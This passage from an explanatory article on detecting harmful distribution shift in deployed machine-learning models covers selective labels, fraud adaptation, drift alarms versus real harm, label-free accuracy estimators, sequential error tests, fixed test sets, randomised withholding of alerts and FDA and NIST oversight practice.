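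The difference is small here, but it can be much larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable models can be arbitrarily far from optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they bring about while its performative risk is as high as possible. A match between predictions and outcomes therefore doesn't show that a model is useful. Even the performatively optimal model minimises only prediction error, unless the designer chooses a loss that also counts harm to patients.

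Gower-Winter and Krempl cite two earlier results on retraining. The first is that naive updating can make models worse when predictions affect outcomes. The second is that if staff rely too heavily on a model, later versions trained on the resulting data produce more false positives.

### When a decision hides the outcome

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of a judge who decides whether to release a defendant on bail. The court can observe whether the defendant returns to court only if the judge grants release. The labels are selective because earlier decisions determine which cases have them.

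Labelled cases usually differ from the rest. Suppose 100 defendants have identical written records. The judge talks to them and releases the 60 who seem most reliable, and six of those fail to return to court. Of the 40 who stay in jail, 12 would have failed to return. The true rate for this kind of record is 18%, but the rate in the labelled data is 10%. A model trained on those data would underestimate the risk of releasing all 100.

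Selective labels can also hide a change for years. Suppose a bank stops lending to workers in a collapsed industry because its model predicts that 20% of them will default. The industry recovers and the true risk falls to 5%, but the application forms look the same, so an input monitor detects nothing. Since the bank makes no loans to these workers, it gets no repayment data to correct the model. Performance monitoring covers only approved applicants, so its results can stay good while the bank turns away thousands of reliable borrowers.

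### When people adapt to the model

Staff change how they work once they have a model. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of radiologists who relied too heavily on software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms and became worse at finding cancers themselves. Early studies had suggested that such software helped. This change would not appear in the images or the software's output, because it is in how the radiologists use them.

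In other cases, the way staff use a model changes its inputs. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a theoretical risk for sepsis models that give a low score when a patient has had few tests. The low score may reassure the doctor, who then delays the tests that could have raised it. Counting tests might reveal this pattern, but the count would also fall if patients were healthier and needed fewer tests.

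The people a model judges may also adapt. *Performative prediction in a stateful world* lists loan applicants who change how they use their credit cards, job applicants who write their CVs for the software that reads them, and scammers who become more sophisticated. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of such behaviour, notes that many theories start from each person's goals. Performative prediction instead assumes that the data change smoothly in response to the model.

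When people adapt to a model, it does not always become less accurate. Suppose a lender's model favours applicants who use less than 30% of their credit limit. One applicant pays off a debt for good, which lowers the risk of default. Another moves the debt elsewhere and moves it back after the loan is approved. Both applications show the same lower credit use. A batch test could detect that many applicants had started to use less of their limit, but not how many had become safer borrowers.

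Unlike a broken sensor, which can produce strange inputs by accident, a fraudster who knows that the bank checks unusual payments will try to make ordinary ones. Fraudsters who succeed therefore make the payments that an OOD detector is least likely to flag.

Suppose a bank handles 200,000 payments a day. Half of them are small, and 100 of the small ones are fraudulent. Fraudsters then replace 100 large payments a day with 300 small ones. The rate of fraud among small payments rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, but their share of all payments rises only from 50% to 50.1%. By the earlier formula, a one-sided batch test needs about 1.5 million payments, or eight days of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the change in share. Weekends and paydays probably move the share by more than 0.1 percentage points. Customers' reports would show the increase in fraud much more clearly, but the fraudsters may have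 changed their methods again by the time the reports arrive.

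## Why an alarm does not show whether the model got worse

The monitors described so far can miss harmful changes and can also raise alarms about harmless ones. A low p-value from a batch test is evidence that recent data differ from the reference data, but not that the model makes more mistakes on the recent data.

### When the data change and accuracy rises

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on one group of users and 80% accurate on another. At first the groups are the same size, so overall accuracy is 87.5%. Then the first group grows to 80% of users:

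0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

The model now makes about a third fewer mistakes, so the shift is benign. But a batch test on the share of users in each group needs only about 20 inputs to detect the shift and raise an alarm.

If the second group had grown to 80% instead, accuracy would have fallen to 83%. Ignoring chance variation, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) would give the same result in both cases, because the mix moves by 30 percentage points either way. The KS gap is 0.3 times the KS gap between the two groups, and MMD² is 0.3² times its value for the two groups.

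There are four possible combinations of alarm and harm:

| | Errors grow | Errors do not grow |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | The patients having surgery in Munich change in spring 2020, and models predict deaths less well | More users come from the group on which the model is accurate |
| **No alarm** | The risk in a hospital's middle band rises from 10% to 30%, with the same inputs | Nothing important changes |

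An alarm indicates that the inputs have shifted. To determine whether the model got worse, the operator needs either labels or an assumption about how the inputs relate to the errors.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Kore and colleagues found a probable example of an alarm without much harm in 239,235 chest X-rays taken at an Ontario hospital group between 2016 and 2020. When the pandemic began, many X-rays showed a previously uncommon hazy pattern in both lungs, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. The monitor applied MMD to compressed versions of the images, combined with the outputs of a model that detects 14 findings. It detected the change after a delay, but the model's average AUROC stayed about the same.

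A stable AUROC does not rule out harm, as the breast screening studies showed. An average over 14 findings can also hide a problem with one of them. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, overall performance measures changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings were more sensitive to the change. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and drift can affect that software too.

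The monitor was much more sensitive to some groups than others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35, but did not raise an alarm for patients aged 65 and over until their number increased by 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. AUROC was fairly stable in most of these experiments, so an earlier alarm did not mean a larger loss of performance.

### Alarms about changes that cannot affect predictions

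In real data, an apparently benign change may do some harm that nobody measured. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, avoided this problem by constructing changes that could not affect a model's predictions. The last layer of their models calculates the logits z from the features h:

z = Wh + b

Adding a change δ to the features leaves the logits the same if Wδ = 0. For example, if a model has two features and its logit is h_1 − h_2, adding 5 to both features does not change the logit.

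Badea and colleagues added changes of this kind, in three sizes, to the features of two public chest X-ray models. MMD on the compressed features raised an alarm in all six tests, while MMD on the logits raised none. The alarms were correct, because the features had changed, but every prediction stayed the same.

The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or rotating them. Across the 60 combinations of model and alteration, the feature monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the logit monitor 52%. To test whether a signal's size indicated the amount of harm, they used each signal to predict how much the Brier score would worsen. Three signals based on the logits or probabilities did better than assuming the average worsening every time, but neither feature-based signal did.

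The ranking depended on how the researchers measured harm, so this result does not show that monitoring outputs is better in general. MMD on the features best predicted losses in AUROC and in F1, which combines precision with sensitivity. In 22 of the 60 combinations, the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates improved.

The alterations were artificial, and both models fell short of the minimum AUROC the researchers had set in advance. But two other models with better AUROCs gave the same result for the artificial alterations. Badea and colleagues conclude that an alarm about the features can justify checking the equipment and image processing. They reserve stronger responses, such as recalibrating or returning to an earlier model, for alarms designed to track harm.

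### Similar scores for different problems

An OOD detector's score for a single input does not show what kind of problem the detector has found either. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. The test inputs were mirror images, images with 20% of their pixels blacked out, images altered slightly to fool the classifier, handwritten digits, and photographs of butterflies.

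The detectors' scores for these five kinds of image overlapped heavily. Mirrored images, which still show the same objects, scored close to familiar images, and so did images altered to fool the classifier.

Mahalanobis distance separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.84, but a small network trained to identify the kind of image from that score was right only 50% of the time. When the familiar data came from ImageNet, the network was right at most 23% of the time with any of the ten standard scores, which is close to guessing.

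Jaziri and colleagues also prove that, except in special cases, different input distributions can produce the same distribution of any single score. Combining all the standard scores raised accuracy to 71% for CIFAR-10 and 34% for ImageNet. Their own method, which compares each image with reconstructions from a diffusion model, reached 71% and 62%. But the network needed labelled examples of each kind of change, so an operator would have to know in advance which kinds to expect.

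### Estimating the new frequency of each answer

Some methods try to estimate harm directly from unlabelled data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) describes one called black-box label-shift estimation, which uses a model's known error rates to work out how common each answer has become.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) sets out the steps. The operator first uses labelled reference data to build a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each prediction for each correct answer. The operator then counts the model's predictions on the new data and calculates which frequencies of correct answers would produce those counts.

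Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who do not. If p is the share of patients with the disease, then:

share flagged = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)

When 10% of patients have the disease, the model flags 17% of all patients. If it later flags 31%, the equation gives p = (0.31 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 30%. The operator can also estimate the new error rate, which is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%, up from 11%.

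The method assumes label shift, so it can fail when a new scanner changes how patients' scans look. Suppose that with the new scanner, the model flags 85% of patients with the disease and 25% of those without it, while the disease rate stays at 10%. The model again flags 31% of patients, so the method estimates a disease rate of 30% and an error rate of 13%, as before, but the real error rate is 24%.

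The method also needs a model that separates the classes reasonably well. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the confusion matrix can amplify small errors in it. If the model flagged 80% of patients with the disease and 75% of the others, the operator would divide by 0.05 instead of 0.7. A one-percentage-point error in the share flagged would then change the estimated disease rate by 20 points.

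*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) tested six methods of estimating class frequencies under several simulated shifts. Methods that coped with label shift did not necessarily cope with other kinds, and none of the six was robust to every shift tested.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), proposed by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimates accuracy from the model's confidence scores. The operator chooses a threshold t on labelled reference data so that:

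share of reference inputs with confidence below t = error rate on reference inputs

The estimated error rate on new data is then the share of new inputs with confidence below t. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 reference images, and exactly 100 of the 1,000 images have confidence below 0.62, so t is 0.62. If 230 of 1,000 new images fall below t, the estimated error rate is 23%. The method only assumes that the number of images below t will still match the number of mistakes after the shift. The images below t do not have to be the ones the model got wrong.

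This often worked well. Across several natural shifts in ImageNet photographs, the best version of ATC was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the model's confidence. ATC did worse when familiar classes contained new kinds of object, such as dog breeds that were not in the training data. In four tests of this type, its average error ranged from 7 to 18 points.

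Concept shift also breaks the method, because the model's confidence stays the same when only the right answer changes.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate a model's accuracy without new labels under every kind of shift. Labelled reference data and unlabelled new inputs are enough to determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data only if we also assume enough about the shift to determine the new P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input.

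In the influenza example, the autumn model puts the chance of influenza at only one in three, even for a patient with a fever. If it predicts the more likely answer, it never predicts influenza, so it is wrong for 10% of autumn patients. In winter, more patients have a fever. If a fever is still as likely to mean influenza as before (covariate shift), the error rate rises to about 17%. If influenza has become more common (label shift), it rises to 40%. The inputs are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the inputs to estimate the error rate must be wrong in at least one of them.

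### Testing whether other models disagree

Disagreement tests are meant to detect inputs whose correct answers the training data don't determine. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces one called Detectron. It trains a second classifier of the same type as the deployed model to agree with that model on the training data but disagree with it on a batch of new inputs. This is hard to do if the training data largely determine the answers for the new inputs.

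The training loss has two parts:

loss = penalty for disagreeing on training data + λ × penalty for agreeing on new inputs

For n new inputs, λ is 1/(n + 1), so disagreeing on all of 20 new inputs counts for 20/21, slightly less than agreeing on one more training example. Detectron trains up to five of these classifiers in turn, each on the inputs where the earlier ones agreed with the deployed model. It then calculates the share of new inputs on which at least one classifier disagreed.

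Even familiar inputs produce some disagreement, so Detectron repeats the process 100 times on held-out familiar data. It raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is higher than on 95% of the familiar batches.

Detectron worked well with very small batches. In a test of shift between hospitals, it detected the shift 97% of the time with ten images of tumour tissue, compared with 42% for the best other method. On heart disease records from different health systems, the better of its two versions detected the shift 45% of the time with ten patients and every time with 50.

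The test assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same. It would miss a new moderation rule, because the rule would not make it easier for the second classifier to disagree with the first.

Detectron can also raise an alarm when the deployed model is still right, because another model can give a different answer even when the first answer is correct. All three shifts in the main experiments reduced accuracy, so the results show how often Detectron detects harmful shifts, but not how often it raises an alarm for harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that it may miss harmful shifts if the type of model is poorly suited to the task.

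### Newer monitors for harmful shift

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes D3M, an algorithm that also tracks disagreement between models. Another approach trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Solozobov describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that monitors these estimates over time to separate harmful shifts from benign ones. Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version on chest X-rays, but their two error models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in errors between images. They do not consider this a fair test of the original method, but it shows that an error model can be hard to train.

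A few true labels can replace some of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small labelled sample with labels that another model generates for a larger set of inputs. As a simplified example, suppose the error rate is 8% when measured with the generated labels. In the labelled sample, the error rate is five points higher with the true labels than with the generated ones, so the corrected estimate is 13%.

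Their monitor raises an alarm only when a cautious lower estimate of the current error exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. It therefore tests for harm directly, and its limit on false alarms holds even if the generated labels are inaccurate.

### The same shift with two possible causes

An operator also needs to know what caused a shift to estimate the harm and choose a remedy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. But it may also fall because a failed table join has filled missing activity with zeros, even though the subscribers are as loyal as before.

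The researchers simulated both changes and compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels. Importance weighting assumes that the users have changed, so it gives more weight to labelled reference users who resemble the current ones. In the two-group example at the start of this section, it would multiply the first group's weight by 1.6 and the second's by 0.4, which gives the correct accuracy of 92%. Optimal transport matches current users to labelled reference users, assuming that only the recorded features have changed and the outcomes have stayed the same.

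This table shows the average error of each estimate, on a scale where F1 runs from 0 to 1:

| Change | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when the shift had the cause it assumes, but when the shift had the other cause or a mixture of the two, the method did worse than assuming no change.

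Leest and colleagues propose using the pipeline's records, such as a log of failed joins, to reproduce a fault on labelled reference data. The operator can then adjust separately for changes in the users, and estimate both the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In tests with simulated faults, separating the fault from the changes in users generally improved both estimates. The method would not help with a fault that the pipeline did not record.

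### How many alarms point to real harm

Benign shifts can make up most of a monitor's alarms even if the statistical test works perfectly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 weekly tests across its models. The test detects 80% of shifts of either kind and has a 5% false alarm rate when nothing has changed. The frequencies in this table are invented:

| State of the data | Weeks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
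| No shift | 890 | 45 |
| Benign shift | 100 | 80 |
| Harmful shift | 10 | 8 |

Only 8 of the 133 alarms, about one in 17, indicate harm. If each investigation takes a day, staff spend 133 days finding those eight cases, and the monitor misses two others.

Even with a stricter test, most alarms would not indicate harm. If larger batches let the company cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and still detect 80% of shifts, it would get about 89 alarms, and one in 11 would indicate harm. Most of the others would be correct alarms about benign shifts. For half of all alarms to indicate harm, the monitor would also have to stop flagging more than 90% of these benign shifts.

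Frequent unhelpful alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or stop responding. If the staff in this example ignored half the alarms at random, they would find four of the ten harmful shifts instead of eight. The sepsis alerts that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off were about patients rather than drift, but drift alarms also take staff time away from other work.

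### Using alarms to direct labelling

The main arguments for alarms are that they take little computation and can come long before the labels. In Badea and colleagues' study, calculating a monitoring signal for 200 X-rays took between 0.02 and 6 milliseconds once the model had processed the images. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels, so that a hospital does not have to run a full evaluation every month. In Toronto, retraining after alarms worked better than retraining at fixed intervals.

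An alarm can also show that a labelled sample no longer represents the users. Suppose the operator of the model with two groups labels 50 cases from each group every month. If the less accurate group grows to 80% of users, this sample will still give an accuracy of about 87.5%, although the true accuracy is now 83%. Once the operator knows that the mix has changed, they can easily correct the estimate.

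Alarms are especially useful if they show where the data changed. Suppose a hospital can label 100 X-rays a month, and a new scanner produces 10% of the hospital's X-rays. A random sample of 100 would include about ten from that scanner. If the model's error rate on the scanner's X-rays is 20%, an estimate from ten of them has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. If an alarm leads the hospital to label 100 X-rays from the new scanner instead, the margin falls to about eight points.

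The hospital would still need some random labelling every month, because a harmful concept shift may never trigger an alarm.

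## What has to be added to detection

Labelling a random sample of cases can reveal nearly any kind of harmful shift, including one nobody suspected. But it is slow, and some shifts need a quicker or more specific check.

### Auditing a random sample

In a labelled audit, staff draw cases at random from everything the model has handled, obtain the correct answers and count the model's mistakes. The sample has to include unflagged cases, because an audit of flagged cases alone shows how many alarms were false but not what the model missed.

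Suppose a breast screening model flagged 90% of cancers at release and the audit should detect a fall to 80%. If p_0 is the old sensitivity and p_1 the new one, the number of cancers needed is:

n = [1.645 × √(p_0(1 − p_0)) + 0.842 × √(p_1(1 − p_1))]² / (p_0 − p_1)²

The constants again stand for a one-sided 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, and the formula gives about 69 cancers. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many takes about 8,600 screens. Google's trial at 12 London sites found 73 cancers between November 2023 and February 2024, so even a large service would need months. Detecting a fall in specificity from 95% to 90% takes only about 150 women without cancer, and about as many screens, because nearly all the women screened are cancer-free.

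Where radiologists read every mammogram anyway, most of these labels cost nothing extra. But if both the radiologists and the model miss a cancer, it may not be found until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, so an early audit makes the model look better than it is.

Sampling patients by predicted risk can reduce the number needed to detect a change. In the earlier example with three risk bands, complications among all patients rose from 7.4% to 11.4%, which takes about 300 randomly chosen patients to detect. In the middle band, they rose from 10% to 30%, which takes only about 25 patients from that band. A hospital that does not know where the risk will change can take 30 patients at random from each band, 90 in total. It can then estimate the overall rate by weighting each band's complication rate by the band's share of patients.

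An audit can fail if the labels are out of date. If moderators keep applying last month's rule, their labels will agree with a model that has learned the same rule. Distorted outcomes also distort the audit, for example when treatment prevents the complication that the model predicted.

### Testing the error rate as labels arrive

Waiting for a full sample of labels may take an operator months, but repeating an ordinary test after every few labels will produce false alarms, as repeated batch tests do. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured these false alarms on systems whose answers are graded by a language model. A common test, repeated after every observation, gave false alarms on 75% of unchanging data streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for continuous use gave false alarms on 3%.

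Tests of this second kind are "anytime-valid", which means that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, however often the operator looks. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the model is still good enough. Suppose the claim is that the screening model misses at most 10% of cancers. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, doubles it at each missed cancer and multiplies it by 8/9 at each detected one. If the model does miss 10%, the average multiplier is:

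0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

The bettor cannot expect to gain, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. Setting the alarm at 20 units therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. If the model misses 20% of cancers from the start, the money reaches 20 units after about 75 cancers on average. That is close to the 69 cancers needed for the single test, even though staff can check the result after every cancer.

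Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a general method for deployed models. The operator first calculates a cautious upper estimate U of the original error rate from labelled reference data. As new labels arrive, the operator updates a cautious lower estimate L_t of the error rate in use. The monitor raises an alarm when:

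L_t > U + tolerated increase

The method requires no assumption about the kind of shift, so it can detect concept shift, and it is designed to ignore shifts that do not increase errors beyond the tolerance. But it needs a large reference sample. Suppose the model was wrong on 8% of reference cases and the operator tolerates an increase of two percentage points. With a simple bound, U is 9.4% for 10,000 reference cases but 12.3% for 1,000. With the smaller sample, the monitor raises no alarm until L_t exceeds 14.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that reduce this margin.

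*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested monitors on language model systems under shifts that changed the scores without causing any additional misses, so any alarm was unnecessary. An error-based monitor raised an alarm in 0.3% of runs, compared with 96.9% for a monitor that looked for any change in the distribution.

This kind of monitor can take a long time to detect a change that comes long after release. For data that change over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since monitoring began. If a model's error rate is 8% for two years and then doubles to 16%, the average takes another eight months to pass 10%, even with unlimited labels. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The operator then controls the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

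The operator also has to choose which error to monitor. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes a monitor for calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The monitor took much longer to detect drift that affected only part of the input range. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors whether a loan model still separates risky from safe borrowers as strongly as its predictions imply. This monitor is designed to ignore changes in the overall default rate. A recession that raises every borrower's risk in the same proportion would not trigger an alarm, so a lender that sets interest rates from predicted default rates would need another monitor for the overall rate.

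The statistical guarantees also depend on assumptions that real data may not meet, such as independence between cases. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), a set of sequential detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting how often a monitor raises an alarm on clean data. It also found that the damage in its experiments came from the automatic response to alarms, and that none of the methods it considered limits the damage from responding to a false alarm.

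### When the labels come late

Labels often arrive too late for this kind of monitoring, according to the study of the Toronto hospitals. The model in that study predicted death within two weeks, which is a short wait compared with the 120 days or more that payment companies allow for fraud reports. Until the labels arrive, there is no way to test the error rate.

Late labels can still limit total harm. Suppose the hospital with three risk bands treats 1,000 patients a month and learns their outcomes after two months. The change in the middle band causes 40 extra complications a month among patients whom staff treat as safe. About 25 outcomes from that band are enough to detect the change, so the hospital could respond after 80 to 90 extra complications. Without the outcomes, the hospital would see 480 extra complications in the first year and have no reason to stop using the old thresholds.

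The delay also depends on the task. A lender has to wait to learn whether a new borrower will repay, but a moderator can label a post in a minute and a radiologist can review an X-ray the same day. An operator who pays for the moderator's or radiologist's time can have labels within a day. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also accepts labels that arrive in delayed batches.

Operators can use fewer true labels if they combine them with labels generated by another model, as in the monitor that Zhang and colleagues proposed. In the earlier example, the generated labels gave an error rate of 8%, and a sample of true labels raised the estimate to 13%. With 100 true labels alone, the margin of error would be about 6.6 percentage points. Adding 10,000 generated labels reduces it to 4.3 points if all the disagreements between the two kinds of label go in the same direction. Achieving the same precision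 with true labels alone would take about 235.

Zhang and colleagues' method requires some true labels in every round, so the operator must still wait when those labels come from future outcomes. To protect people in the meantime, the operator needs checks that do not depend on new outcomes.

### Rerunning cases with known answers

A fixed test set can reveal some faults within minutes. The operator stores, say, 200 cases with their correct answers and the model's scores at release. After each update to the software, database or hosted model, the operator reruns the same cases. Differences between patients cannot explain a changed score, because the patients are the same. Most classifiers should return exactly the old scores, so even one change is a reason to investigate.

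Equifax could have used such a set to test its scoring server after each change. A company that rents a language model could ask it the same questions every night to check whether the host has replaced it. Because the model's wording can vary from run to run, the company would compare the share of correct answers with its usual range.

Known cases can also test the source of the labels. *Who Drifted* uses what it calls anchor observations to tell whether a change came from a language model system or from the model that grades it.

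The stored cases test only the steps after the point where they enter the system. If a hospital stores patients' records as they appear in its database, rerunning them tests the database query and the model, but not the laboratory. If the laboratory changes its troponin units, the stored results keep the old units, so the model's scores on them don't change. To test a laboratory or a scanner, the hospital has to send something physical through it, such as a control blood sample or a test object for X-rays.

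Fixed test cases also miss changes in the right answer. Suppose the stored label for a post naming someone accused of a crime is "acceptable". After the platform bans such posts, the old classifier's output still matches the stored label, so it passes the test. The team has to relabel the set whenever a rule changes, so somebody has to tell them about the change.

Even without a new rule, a fixed test set can stop resembling current cases. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for deciding whether a retrained medical model may replace the one in use. The paper tests it on a model that outlines brain tumours, scored from 0 to 1 by how closely its outlines overlap with reference outlines. The seventh retrained version scored 0.742 on the fixed test set. The next five scored between 0.698 and 0.723, so the framework rejected them all. Over the same period, the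 score on each new batch of scans rose from 0.892 to as high as 0.931. The new batches contained different patients, who may have been easier cases. But if future patients resemble them, the fixed set may be blocking useful updates.

### Recording changes and running old and new side by side

A change record lists what changed, when, and who can explain it. It should cover scanner software, laboratory codes, database structures, suppliers and the rules that determine the right answer. No test on the posts could warn a model's team that a new moderation rule starts on Monday, but if policy staff tell the team on Thursday, it can send the affected posts to human reviewers from the first day.

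The record also makes alarms easier to interpret. Faust and colleagues sorted the errors in their palliative care system into technical faults, shifts with a known cause, shifts without one, and losses of performance. With a good record, staff can find the cause of many unexplained shifts without a long investigation. In Scotland, the dates of the software upgrades explained why the AI's recall rate had jumped on different mammography machines in different months.

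If the old and new versions can both run, the operator can compare them on the same inputs before release, which takes far fewer cases than a batch test. In the invented version of the Equifax error, 12% of scores moved by 25 points in the same direction, and a lender needed about 6,900 applications for an 80% chance of detecting it. If Equifax had scored the same applications with both versions of the software, it would have needed only 24 for a 95% chance of finding at least one changed score.

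A new version may also need a new threshold, as happened after the mammography upgrades. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* tested this by replacing one language model with a smaller one in a system that aimed to miss the right answer no more than 10% of the time. The system missed it 8.9% of the time with a threshold based on fresh data from the new model, and 15.4% of the time with one based on the old model's scores.

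A side-by-side run shows where two versions disagree but not which one is right, so staff still have to label some of the disagreements. Staff also cannot run one if the hospital has already replaced the old scanner or the host has retired the old model. The record of changes depends on people announcing them, and participants in workshops organised by Rao and colleagues named the pace of vendors' releases as an obstacle. Some changes go unannounced, because fraudsters do not report their new methods and a hospital's patients may switch painkillers without telling anyone.

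### Withholding the model's output at random

When a model's alerts change what happens to people, labelled outcomes no longer show whether its predictions were right. In the earlier example, a complication rate of 20% among flagged patients could mean that an effective treatment halved a 40% risk or that an ineffective one left a 20% risk unchanged.

The hospital could tell these explanations apart by randomly choosing some flagged patients and not acting on their alerts. About 30 such patients would give it an 80% chance of detecting a 40% risk. But if the treatment works, about six of the 30 would have a complication that treatment would have prevented.

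The danger to patients whose alerts are withheld limits when a hospital can use the method. Withholding alerts is easier to justify while clinicians do not know whether the alerts help, and when an ethics committee supervises. It becomes much harder once there is good evidence that they help. Doctors can still treat patients they recognise as ill without the alert, which reduces the danger. Because of this treatment, the comparison measures the effect of the alert, and the risk without any treatment remains unknown.

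Some designs expose fewer people to harm. A hospital can randomise only patients whose predicted risk is close to the operating threshold, where the right decision is least clear. The results of such a trial may not apply to patients at higher risk. The hospital can also introduce a model ward by ward in random order.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a possible adaptive trial of a sepsis model in which researchers would analyse the results periodically and stop using the model for any group of patients it seemed to harm. That group would return to standard care, and the researchers would retrain the model on data collected during the pause before trying it again. Those data would be free of the model's influence, but they would come only from groups that had shown signs of harm.

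The bank that stopped lending to workers in a collapsed industry could make about 30 loans to randomly chosen applicants from that group. If their risk of default had fallen from 20% to 5%, the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the risk were still 20%, about six of the loans would fail. The bank would bear much of that loss, although borrowers who couldn't repay would suffer too. A court can't reasonably run the same kind of test, because it would have to release randomly chosen defendants whom a judge considers dangerous.

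### User reports and the authority to switch off

People who use a model may notice problems that nobody thought to measure. Nurses' complaints led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off its sepsis alerts in 2020. Such complaints reveal false alarms better than missed cases, because a nurse sees every unnecessary alert but may never learn that the model failed to flag a patient with sepsis.

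The number of user reports is a poor estimate of the error rate. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that users tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, or answer only when unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people do not report problems if it takes too much effort or they don't know they can.

National reporting systems have a similar gap. Afdideh and colleagues describe a review of 943 adverse event reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about 823 medical devices that use machine learning, from 2010 to 2023. The review found the system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. Drift does not count as an adverse event, so a gradual decline in performance may never produce a report.

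Detecting a problem protects people only if somebody acts on it. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports similar concerns from Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a medical-device safety nonprofit. He urged hospitals to settle, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. The article distinguishes between the authority to override the tool immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide that it is safe to use again.

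The Mayo Clinic team made specific people responsible for checking its monitoring platform. Four team members took turns, a month at a time, and checked it every Monday and Thursday. A check usually took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. The team kept this job separate from the model developer's, which was mainly to retrain the model when necessary. A fault that began just after Thursday's check could still go unnoticed for four days, although some errors were found in other ways.

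Four colours showed clinical staff how far to rely on the model. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change in layout. Yellow meant that performance might be worse, for example because the scores were a day old, and staff could use the tool at their discretion. Red meant a serious error, such as a missing input feature, and staff were not to use the tool until the team had fixed it. Stopping use of the model is safe only if staff can still do the work without it.

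### Rules and practice in late 2026

Regulators increasingly expect monitoring after release, but they say little about how to do it. The March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues sets no requirements, but it lists problems, including missing ground-truth labels and the difficulty of setting performance baselines. Workshop participants also asked for agreed thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction.

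By June 2026, the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to Afdideh and colleagues. The FDA's main tool for managing updates is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The agency finalised its non-binding guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), and Afdideh and colleagues cite a version from August 2025. The plans cover changes the manufacturer makes to its device, so a hospital's new laboratory code or scanner upgrade can still go unanticipated.

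The FDA has also asked for advice on measuring how devices perform in use. On November 18, 2026, Schabacker announced that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a framework for tracking performance over time and across hospitals, and that it was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also covers AI and has begun to receive reports, which could help with individual incidents.

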